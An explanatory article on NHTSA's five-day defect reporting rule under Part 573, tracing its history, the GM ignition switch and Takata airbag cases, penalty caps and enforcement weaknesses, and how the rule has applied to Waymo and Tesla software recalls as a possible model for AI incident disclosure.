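# NHTSA's five-day defect reporting rule as a model for AI incident disclosure

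## What must a carmaker report within five working days, and what follows?

In the United States, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it within five working days to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. The company must then notify the owners and fix the defect for free. Recalls are routine and often very large. In November 2026, for example, Honda and Toyota together recalled more than 1.18 million vehicles in the US over airbag and engine faults, according to *Honda, Toyota recall over a million vehicles over airbag, camshaft risks* (Vimal, 2026).

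The reporting rule dates from 1971. It has drawn new interest because lawmakers now want companies that build powerful AI systems to disclose serious incidents, and some writers on AI policy loosely cite NHTSA as a precedent. Nobody appears to have written the five-day rule itself into an AI bill. Whether it would work for AI depends on how the rule works, which is easy to get wrong. The five working days do not start with the first crash or the first complaint, and the report due at the end of them can be quite incomplete.

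### From evidence to repair

A safety-related defect is a flaw in a vehicle or part that poses an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Evidence of a defect usually builds up over time through warranty claims, drivers' complaints, dealer reports and perhaps a lawsuit after a crash. This evidence alone does not oblige the manufacturer to file a defect report; the duty arises with a determination, which is the decision that a defect exists and affects safety. What counts as having decided is disputed, and was the central issue in the General Motors and Takata cases. The same duty applies to a noncompliance, which is a failure to meet a federal motor vehicle safety standard. NHTSA can also make the determination itself, over the manufacturer's objection.

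The deadline comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), better known as Part 573, and the notice itself goes by the name of a Part 573 report. Within the five working days the manufacturer has to supply:

- its full name and any brand name;
- the vehicles that may have the defect, by make, line, model year and dates of manufacture, with an explanation of how the company arrived at that group and how it differs from similar vehicles outside the recall;
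- a description of the defect, its location in the vehicle and the risk it poses.

The manufacturer may submit the remaining information later if it does not have it yet. This includes the total number of vehicles, the estimated percentage with the defect, the repair plan and the dates for notifying owners. It also includes a chronology of the events that led to the determination, with a summary of the warranty claims and field reports and the dates the company received them. The manufacturer must submit this information within five working days of confirming that it is accurate. If new information changes the list of vehicles, the total or the repair plan, the manufacturer has five working days to correct the report.

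A company can, and sometimes must, report a defect before it knows how to fix it or how many cars are affected. The chronology is one of the items that can be filed after the initial report, although it probably reveals the most about whether the company knew of the problem and delayed acting on it.

A manufacturer that considers its defect too trivial to matter can petition NHTSA for an exemption from the recall. It must still report the defect first and say in the report that it plans to petition. It then has 30 days to file the petition.

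The carmaker must then notify owners, for which NHTSA allows 60 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* (2026), either a determination or the filing of a Part 573 report creates this duty, so a company that files as a precaution must still tell its customers unless NHTSA grants an exemption. There is no fixed deadline for notifying dealers. NHTSA (2005) recounted that it had first proposed five days, then switched to "a reasonable time", on a schedule that the manufacturer submits with its Part 573 report. Once notified, a dealer may still advertise an affected new car but may not deliver it to a buyer until it is fixed.

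The remedy may be a repair, a replacement or a refund. Owners who already paid for a repair can claim the money back. For a safety-related defect, the reimbursement plan must cover at least the year before the manufacturer's report.

The manufacturer then reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter, for six quarters or until it has fixed every vehicle, whichever comes sooner. It states how many vehicles it has repaired, how many turned out to need no repair, and how many it could not reach because they were exported, stolen or scrapped or because the owner never received the letter. If too few owners respond, NHTSA can require a second round of letters under a power Congress added in 1991.

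### What parts suppliers owe

A carmaker is responsible for defects in any part that was in the car when it left the factory, including parts bought from suppliers. If the supplier sold the faulty part to only one carmaker, a report from either company satisfies both companies' duty to report. If several carmakers used the part, the supplier must report on the part and each carmaker must report on its own vehicles.

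A carmaker's report must also name the company that made the defective component, and a supplier's report must name every manufacturer that bought it. NHTSA added this requirement in 1995, along with the one that makes manufacturers explain how they chose the vehicles to recall. In *Petitions for Rulemaking, Defect and Noncompliance Orders* (1995), NHTSA explained that several manufacturers had recently had to expand recalls after more vehicles turned out to have the same defect, and that drivers had been at risk in the meantime. Knowing the supplier's name from the start, the agency could immediately find out who else had bought the part.

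The carmakers' trade association and the bus maker Blue Bird objected that a blanket duty was an unnecessary burden, because NHTSA could already ask for this information in any individual recall. The agency answered that it might not know which recalls to ask about. Its argument seems better, since at that stage the manufacturer knows who supplied the part and the agency does not.

### Why the deadline is so short

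In March 1971, the truck maker International Harvester asked NHTSA to extend the deadline from five working days to 15 days because its computers could not produce two of the required items any faster. Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied for the agency that no change was necessary because the regulation already allowed manufacturers to send missing information as it became available. Carter, then an acting associate administrator, added that the agency had not designed the requirements around manufacturers' existing ways of gathering data, and that some companies might have to change theirs.

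Carter gave no reason for choosing five working days over, say, seven, but the exchange shows why a short deadline is workable. The manufacturer has already decided that the defect exists, so it needs no more time to investigate that question, and it can leave gaps in the first report. NHTSA has since tightened the rule by listing the minimum that the first report must contain and setting a time limit for the rest.

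NHTSA set the five-working-day deadline. In the U.S. Code, Congress required only that a manufacturer give notification "within a reasonable time" after first deciding that a safety-related defect or noncompliance exists.

### The law behind the rule

The rule rests on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, or Safety Act, which Congress moved into Title 49 of the U.S. Code in 1994 without changing its substance. The Act required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The defect reporting regulation followed, and NHTSA's *FMVSR Interpretation*, another letter from 1971, gives its effective date as October 1 of that year. The Act did not yet require manufacturers to pay for repairs. Congress added that requirement in 1974, and recalls have included a free remedy ever since.

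Nobody in 1966 expected recalls to become the center of the system. According to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Congress created NHTSA mainly to write standards that would push carmakers to develop safety technology they would not have developed on their own. Until 1974 the agency largely did that. The industry challenged the standards in court before they took effect, and NHTSA suffered what Mashaw and Harfst call devastating losses. Judges were far friendlier to its recalls. Congress also signaled that it preferred recalls to new standards, the Reagan administration's deregulation added to the pressure, and by the mid-1980s NHTSA had mostly stopped writing new standards. When it resumed around 2000, it tended to require equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

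Mashaw and Harfst attribute this to American legal culture, which in their view distrusts government orders issued in advance but accepts penalties and compensation once a product has failed. The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed their history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013, saying that the data support neither the supposed slowdown in rulemaking nor the surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst respond to quantitative critics in general that counts across many agencies are hard to compare, and that nobody has specified how much rulemaking would be normal.

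Whoever is right about the trend, recalls in some recent years have covered more vehicles than Americans bought new. Mashaw and Harfst also write that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect on motor vehicle safety". That claim is about fleet-wide statistics, so many individual recalls may still have removed a real danger. But on their account the recall system survived largely because courts and politicians would tolerate it, so its long survival is weak evidence that it saves lives.

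### Two other duties that people confuse with it

A manufacturer files a Part 573 report once it has decided that there is a defect. Manufacturers must also regularly send NHTSA raw data, whether or not they have reached such a decision. Failures of Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, led Congress to add this second duty through the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in November 2000. Congress wanted the agency to be able to spot a pattern itself, without waiting for a company to admit to one.

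NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) implemented the Act through a system of early warning reporting, now in Part 579 of the regulations. Larger vehicle manufacturers must describe each incident in which someone blames a death or injury in the United States on a possible defect, even if the manufacturer disagrees. They must also report death claims from abroad if the vehicle is substantially similar to one on sale in the US. They mostly send totals for property damage, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, broken down by model, model year and component, along with copies of certain field reports. They also report production figures, so that NHTSA can tell whether a model has many complaints because it has a problem or because there are more of them on the road.

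Small manufacturers report only deaths. The 2002 rule set the threshold at 500 vehicles a year in a given category, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* (2009) later changed the thresholds. Reports are quarterly, and NHTSA has extended the filing deadline from 30 to 60 days after the quarter ends. Early warning reporting is therefore much slower than the five-day rule once a manufacturer has made a determination, but it can also be much faster because it does not depend on the manufacturer ever making one.

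The remaining duty is to answer NHTSA's questions. When the agency investigates a possible defect, it can demand records and information, and the company has to respond even if it denies that anything is wrong. Members of the public can petition for an investigation, though NHTSA may turn them down for lack of staff or because it doubts that it would win in court. An investigation may end with the agency determining that a defect exists and ordering a recall. It never has to end with a finding that the vehicle is safe. In 1995 NHTSA deleted the provision for such findings from its rules, over an objection from Honda, which said that the public would be left in doubt. The agency replied that proving the absence of a defect would use up resources that it needed elsewhere. (Since 2021 a further order, the Standing General Order, has required reports of certain crashes involving automated and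 driver-assistance vehicles.)

### What a violation costs

A manufacturer that fails to report or recall as the law requires faces a civil penalty with a simple formula. The law sets a maximum amount per violation, counts each vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series of violations. The eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026), from the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, put the figures in August 2026 at $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series. For a recall of *N* vehicles, then:

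maximum penalty = the smaller of *N* × $27,874 and $139,356,994

The maximum penalty reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles, a tiny recall. For a million vehicles, the cap lowers the maximum from nearly $28 billion to about $139 per vehicle. For any mass-market car, then, the cap sets the maximum penalty, and leaving one more defective vehicle unreported adds nothing to it.

The penalties used to be far lower. The U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* put the penalty before the TREAD Act at $1,000 per violation, and an older version of the statute, the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30165*, sets it at $5,000 with a cap of $15 million. By 2014 the figures were $7,000 and $35 million. NHTSA (2016) completed a threefold increase, to $21,000 and $105 million. Inflation adjustments account for the rest, most recently in the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025*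 (2024).

The penalty for withholding early warning data or refusing to answer an investigation is the same $27,874, but it applies per violation per day. The cap is the same size, so a single unanswered demand would take more than thirteen years to reach it. The specific penalty for a company that knowingly certifies false information to the agency is smaller, at $6,823 a day and no more than $1,364,624 in all.

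## When does the clock start, and why did GM and Takata report so late?

The five working days begin only when the company itself determines that a defect exists. This is the rule's weak point, because a company that keeps studying a problem without ever deciding that it is a safety-related defect could in principle postpone its report forever.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with General Motors (GM), a manufacturer must give notice when it "learns" of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety. The statute therefore seems to allow a company that knows all about a fault not to report it, as long as the company sincerely thinks the fault does not affect safety.

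### "Should have determined"

GM relied on that reading in court in 1983. The government had sued it over 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars", such as the Chevrolet Citation, whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early when the driver braked. GM argued that it owed notice and repairs only after it had actually made a determination, and that the statute did not require it to make one. It also argued that the government could not sue until NHTSA had finished investigating and ordered a recall.

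The federal judge rejected both arguments. In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, Jackson (1983) wrote that the duty to report exists with or without an order from the agency, and that it would make no sense to let a manufacturer escape it by "declining, however innocently, to reach its own conclusion" about safety. After 113 days of trial, Jackson (1987) restated in *United States v. General Motors Corp* that a manufacturer must notify and repair whether it "actually determined, or it should have determined" that its vehicles have a safety-related defect. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats a company as knowing what it ought to have concluded.

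GM still won because the government failed to prove a defect. Jackson held that drivers' accounts of skidding could not show what was wrong with the brakes. Engineering tests suggested that the X-cars were less prone to rear lock-up than most of their competitors, and the X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in a skidding accident. GM's internal papers did show that test drivers had reported premature lock-ups before the cars went on sale, and that management had set up a task force to look into them. But Jackson wrote that without a proven defect, the papers showed only that engineers had not yet invented perfect brakes.

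So constructive knowledge helps the government only if it can first prove the defect, which it failed to do here after more than three years in court. The principle also has limited weight as precedent, because a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges and the "should have determined" wording comes from a footnote in a case the government lost. GM and Takata later settled with NHTSA, so no court had to rule on when either company should have determined that a defect existed.

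### GM's ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not deploy in a crash.

GM has said it knew of a problem with certain switches as far back as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. It first reported the defect to NHTSA in February 2014. To find out why it took so long, the company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

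Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that one engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. When new cars began to stall, GM's engineers knew the switch was the cause but did not consider stalling a safety issue. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would also fail when the key slipped, so they debated in various committees whether any of the fixes was worth the money.

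One of these committees, known as VAPIR, should have caught the mistake. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), it deliberately included engineers from across the vehicle's systems because they were supposed to recognize when a fault in one part affected another. Valukas also could not establish who had been in charge, writing that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable" (quoted in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014, by NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys). This is a serious problem for the reporting rule, because its clock starts with a decision.

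In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number. The switch therefore appeared unchanged, and for years investigators could not understand why the accident data differed so sharply before and after the 2008 model year.

Outsiders linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures much sooner than GM did. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounted how a state trooper named Young, investigating a fatal Cobalt crash, found a 2006 GM bulletin telling dealers about the switch and five complaints to federal regulators about stalling. Young concluded that the ignition had slipped into the accessory position before the crash, causing the airbags to fail. A team from Indiana University made the same connection in 2007. GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating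 the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

By 2011 GM staff knew there was a pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts and that the switch might be to blame. The company's outside lawyers warned that it might face punitive damages. The investigation still made little progress until 2013, when an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and showed that GM had changed the design. GM took another 10 months to order a recall.

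Accounts differ on whether GM's delay came from confusion or concealment. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, and GM dismissed 15 employees. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the findings a corporate defense against criminal charges and said they omitted evidence that senior managers had regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. Valukas was also not a neutral party, since the agreement that settled the criminal case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *General Motors Company* (2015), is addressed to him and two colleagues at his law firm.

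GM's admissions in that case are the best evidence about the last part of the delay. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, the company admitted that it failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014. Courthouse News reported that GM officials knew by the spring of 2012 that the defect had caused fatal accidents. If so, GM took about 20 months to file a report that was due within five working days. Valukas's account of confused engineers may well be right about the earlier years.

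GM eventually reported the defect in three stages, as the consent order records:

| Date in 2014 | Vehicles covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Chevrolet Cobalt (2005–2007) and Pontiac G5 (2007) | 619,122 |
| February 25 | Chevrolet HHR, Pontiac Solstice, Saturn Ion and Saturn Sky, various years from 2003 to 2007 | 748,024 |
| March 28 | Later models that may have received a faulty switch during a repair | 823,788 |

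The last group was so large because repair shops had used about 90,000 of the faulty switches, and poor records left GM unable to tell which cars they were in. It had to recall every car that might have one. GM also filed more detailed chronologies about two weeks after each of the first two reports. On February 26, the day after the second report, NHTSA opened an investigation into the timing.

GM at first counted at least 13 deaths, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. By September 2015, the known toll had also risen, to at least 124 deaths, with 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

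### Sixteen dollars a car

In May 2014 GM admitted that it had failed to notify NHTSA within five working days. At the maximum then in force, $7,000 per vehicle, an uncapped penalty could have reached:

2,190,934 vehicles × $7,000 = $15,336,538,000

The cap held it to $35 million, which GM paid in full:

$35,000,000 ÷ 2,190,934 vehicles ≈ $16 per vehicle

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) called this a record and asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million, or about $137 per vehicle. Congress later raised it to $105 million.

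The criminal case cost GM far more than the civil penalty for reporting late. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015), prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA. They agreed to defer prosecution if GM forfeited $900 million, about 26 times the civil penalty, and accepted an independent monitor. The reporting duty did matter, since one of the two charges was about what GM had hidden from the regulator. But a company estimating its potential losses in advance would have had much more to fear from prosecutors than from the civil penalty.

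The conduct the consent order required may have mattered more than the money. Under paragraph 24, GM may not delay a meeting to decide on a recall because it has not yet found the precise cause of a defect, identified a remedy or prepared a plan for one. The regulation already let a manufacturer file its first report without a repair plan, but that did not help if the committee never met to make a determination. Paragraph 24 applies only to GM, but unlike most of GM's duties under the order, it did not expire after three years.

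For one year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering in vehicles already on the road. The agency could therefore see what GM was looking into without waiting for GM to determine that a defect existed.

### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of propellant. In a crash, the propellant burns and produces the gas that fills the bag. In some inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata, the propellant burned too fast, burst the canister and shot pieces of metal at the people in the car.

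The first known rupture happened in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Takata blamed an overfilled inflator and considered the rupture an isolated event. In 2004 an airbag ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama, and Honda says Takata assured it that this was an anomaly. Two former employees told the New York Times that Takata then secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards, and that after two of the inflators cracked, executives ordered the data deleted. Takata told the committee that it had tested no scrapyard airbags in 2004.

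Three more inflators ruptured in Honda Civics in the first half of 2007. That September Takata gave Honda its explanation, which was that moisture had got into propellant made during a few weeks in late 2000. More than a year passed before the first recall, and then the recalls kept growing:

- In November 2008 Honda recalled 3,940 cars in the US with inflators from the suspect lots.
- In July 2009 it recalled about 440,000, after Takata shifted the blame to one of the presses that formed the propellant into tablets. Exploding inflators appear to have killed two drivers that year.
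- In April 2011 it recalled 833,277, because it could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators. It added another 272,779 in December.

Each early Takata recall was based on a theory about the cause, and cars that did not fit the theory stayed on the road. In June 2015, after eight deaths and more than 100 injuries, Takata still could not identify the root cause. Paragraph 24 of the GM order would not have solved this problem, because a company that reports a defect before understanding it warns people sooner but may badly underestimate how many cars are affected.

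In November 2009, NHTSA opened an investigation into the scope and timing of Honda's recalls. Takata told the agency that no other carmaker had received the same or substantially similar inflators. NHTSA closed the investigation in May 2010, satisfied with the recalls' scope and timing. It did not open another investigation into the inflators until June 2014.

In the meantime Takata had found more faults, and in April 2013 it reported a possible defect in passenger-side inflators it had sold to Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda, GM and BMW. At a plant in Washington state, a machine operator had switched off the function that rejected badly pressed tablets, and at a plant in Mexico some tablets may have been exposed to moisture. Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW then issued recalls.

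A carmaker cannot avoid the consequences of its supplier's defect determination just by disagreeing with it. GM tried to do so with a later set of Takata reports, arguing that the design of its trucks and their inflators made the defect inconsequential. In *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect*, NHTSA refused to release GM from notifying owners and providing a remedy. This may be the system's strongest answer to a company that will not decide whether a defect exists, because another company in its supply chain can decide first.

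Supplier reporting works only if the supplier is honest. Takata filed broader defect reports in May 2015 under a first consent order. In a second order that November, it admitted that it had failed to report a known defect in time and had given NHTSA selective and inaccurate test data. It agreed to pay $70 million in cash, with another $130 million due if it broke its commitments, and accepted an outside monitor. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud for giving carmakers falsified test results and agreed to pay $1 billion. By January 2023, NHTSA had confirmed 24 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the US from ruptured Takata inflators, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023).

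### Does enforcement work?

NHTSA can determine that a defect exists even if the company will not, so how well the agency uses its own evidence matters. When the Department of Transportation (DOT) penalized GM in 2014, it said that NHTSA had reviewed the Cobalt's airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 but lacked the data to open a formal investigation. The department's own auditors were more critical of NHTSA.

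NHTSA had been receiving evidence of GM's ignition switch defect since 2003. By the time of the recall, it had 9,266 consumer complaints about the affected vehicles, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Most of these were probably about other problems, but some described the defect exactly. In June 2005, one Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM. It said the slightest touch to the ignition could shut the car off while it was moving, and called this a recall issue "if there ever was one".

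NHTSA also had the trooper's report, which GM sent in June 2007. Two employees of the agency's Office of Defects Investigation reviewed it without noting the link between the switch and the airbags. Officials later told the auditors that they had been unsure when the airbags were supposed to deploy. In November 2007 the office considered a proposal to investigate, decided against it and did not record why. The employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over.

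Early warning reporting did not help much either. Manufacturers choose from 24 broad codes to describe faults in vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components. GM filed one employee's account of the switch problem under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another's under "Electrical". NHTSA staff said that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". The agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance, and the office's director told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA employees had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

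Consumer complaints were NHTSA's main source of leads, and a single employee screened them first. That employee received about 330 complaints a day, spent roughly half the day on other work, judged each complaint within seconds and passed on about one in ten. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* also found that the agency had been slow to act on recommendations from 2011.

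The agency then reorganized, and its defects staff grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations it opened each year barely changed. In the 2023 audit, 26 of the 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed NHTSA's own time targets. Preliminary evaluations, which are meant to take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. The average was lower in the 2021 sample, at 296 days, but half of its eight investigations were still open, and seven had missed their targets.

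These figures probably make the system look worse than it is. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations, partly because manufacturers often agree to a recall during informal talks with the agency. Still, a company has less reason to agree early if it knows a formal investigation would take years.

Penalties for late recalls have gone up since the GM case. Hyundai and Kia agreed to a combined $210 million in 2020, and Ford to $165 million in 2024, although each settlement deferred part of the money or set it aside for the company to spend on safety improvements. Congress also created rewards for whistleblowers in 2015, as the Senate staff report on Takata had urged. If the penalties exceed $1 million, an employee who provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer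 whose information led to the Hyundai and Kia settlements.

Rewards like this address the rule's weak point more directly than higher penalties do. The hardest thing to prove in a late-reporting case is what the company knew and when, and often only its own engineers can say. But NHTSA still needs staff to follow up on their reports, and it lost many of its employees in the federal job cuts of 2025.

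## How does the rule work when the driver is an AI system?

NHTSA applies the five-day rule to self-driving cars just as it does to cars with bad ignition switches. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has issued at least six recalls since May 2025 over the way its software drives. These recalls are the closest we have to direct evidence of how the rule works for AI.

### Software as vehicle equipment

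The Safety Act covers defects in "motor vehicle equipment", which includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, and its definition of a defect includes defects in performance. Neither definition mentions software, but NHTSA reads them to include it. In an enforcement bulletin on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) wrote that software has a defect once "the engineering or root cause of the hazard is known", even if it has never failed on the road. A company that finds a dangerous bug in its cars therefore cannot wait for a crash before reporting it. The bulletin only gives the agency's views and is not a regulation, but Waymo and Tesla have both filed Part 573 reports about software alone.

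The bulletin's test is harder to apply to software that learned some of its behavior from examples, because engineers may see a car do something dangerous without knowing why. But in a 1975 case about wheels on GM trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect from a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

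On April 11, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving while the company improved its handling of closures, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers found and dealt with the causes.

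A second body, the Safety Board, took up the problem on June 1 and asked for more information. On June 8 it decided to conduct a recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's report to June 12, four working days after that decision and 62 days after the first incident. Waymo therefore met the five-day deadline with one working day to spare.

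The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway driving. Their software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car if it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16, returned to the freeways on June 25, and finished updating the fleet on June 29.

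Waymo knew which software every car was running, whereas GM could not trace its faulty replacement switches. Waymo also owned every car, so it didn't have to send recall letters to owners who might ignore them. But most of the cars that GM recalled over those replacements probably had a good switch, while Waymo estimated that 100% of its recalled vehicles had the defect, because a flaw in one version of the software affects every car running it.

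The June fix does not seem to have been enough. Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19 it filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. It said that nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo attributes the new incidents to "unusual circumstances", so this may not be quite the same fault it fixed in June.

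### A fix that came before the decision

Sometimes a software update creates the defect. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble with school buses. Then a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains this sequence, so the cause of a software fault can sometimes be identified. Here the cause was a bad interaction between two features that were each reasonable, rather than a broken part.

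The first known incident happened on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. Waymo's engineers identified the behavior that month, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. A week later, Topka wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company would file a recall for any fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one on December 2, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

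Waymo had therefore finished the repair 15 days before the five-day clock started. That is unlikely with a faulty switch, because owners must hear about a recall before they can bring in their cars. A company that controls its software can fix a dangerous fault across the whole fleet without telling anyone, and decide later whether it was a safety-related defect. The gap was much longer in an earlier case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed on May 12, covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release.

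Waymo called the school-bus recall "voluntary", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Companies often use this word when NHTSA has not ordered a recall, but the reporting duty still applies.

The school-bus case suggests that late reporting can be more than a paperwork problem, even when a company says its cars are already fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB, the independent federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into incidents in Austin from January 2026. Waymo has responded that it has had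 no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both accounts could be right if a later update fixed what the first one did not. The formal recall gave NHTSA a stated defect, remedy and completion date to check against the evidence, which a quiet patch would not have done.

Waymo can decide on a recall much faster than it did over school buses. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, that same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive. It decided on a recall four days later, before it had a final fix.

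| Waymo recall | First listed incident | Decision to recall | Days between | Software fix finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | 71 | November 17, 2025 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 4 | Still in development when Waymo reported |
| Construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | 58 | June 29, 2026 |

A case involving a flooded road is perhaps easier to decide than one involving a car that edges past a bus, but the law left the timing of all three decisions largely to Waymo.

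### Tesla and the driver's attention

Tesla's Autopilot software needs a human driver who is paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, at first because Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but it decided on a recall on December 5 and reported it on December 12, five working days later.

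The remedy was an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent and added more checks on whether the driver was paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the update were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

The update should be judged by whether the crash rate fell and by how much, not by whether crashes continued, since two million cars will have some crashes however good the warnings are. But NHTSA's complaint about opting in is strong whatever the rate, because it is odd to let drivers turn off a setting that is needed to make the car safe. Tesla's problem was also harder to fix than Waymo's, because the recall had to change how people behave, and installing software on every car does not guarantee that.

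### Crashes as a trigger

Under the Standing General Order, a crash, rather than a defect determination, triggers the reporting requirement. The company must report the crash even if it believes its software was not at fault.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covered automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance such as Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. For the more serious crashes, a company had to report within one calendar day of notice and send an update at ten days. Notice meant information from any source, in any form, verified or not, according to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS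 Technologies* (2023).

An amendment to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that took effect on June 16, 2025 gives companies five days, instead of one, to report the most severe crashes. Companies report less severe crashes of automated vehicles monthly, and only if property damage passes a threshold. The order was still in force in 2026, and NHTSA had published crash data up to May 15 of that year.

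Unlike the Part 573 deadline, this one runs in calendar days rather than working days and starts when the company receives notice of a crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation that day. The report was required without anyone first determining that the software was defective, and it came sooner than early warning reporting, which could have taken months.

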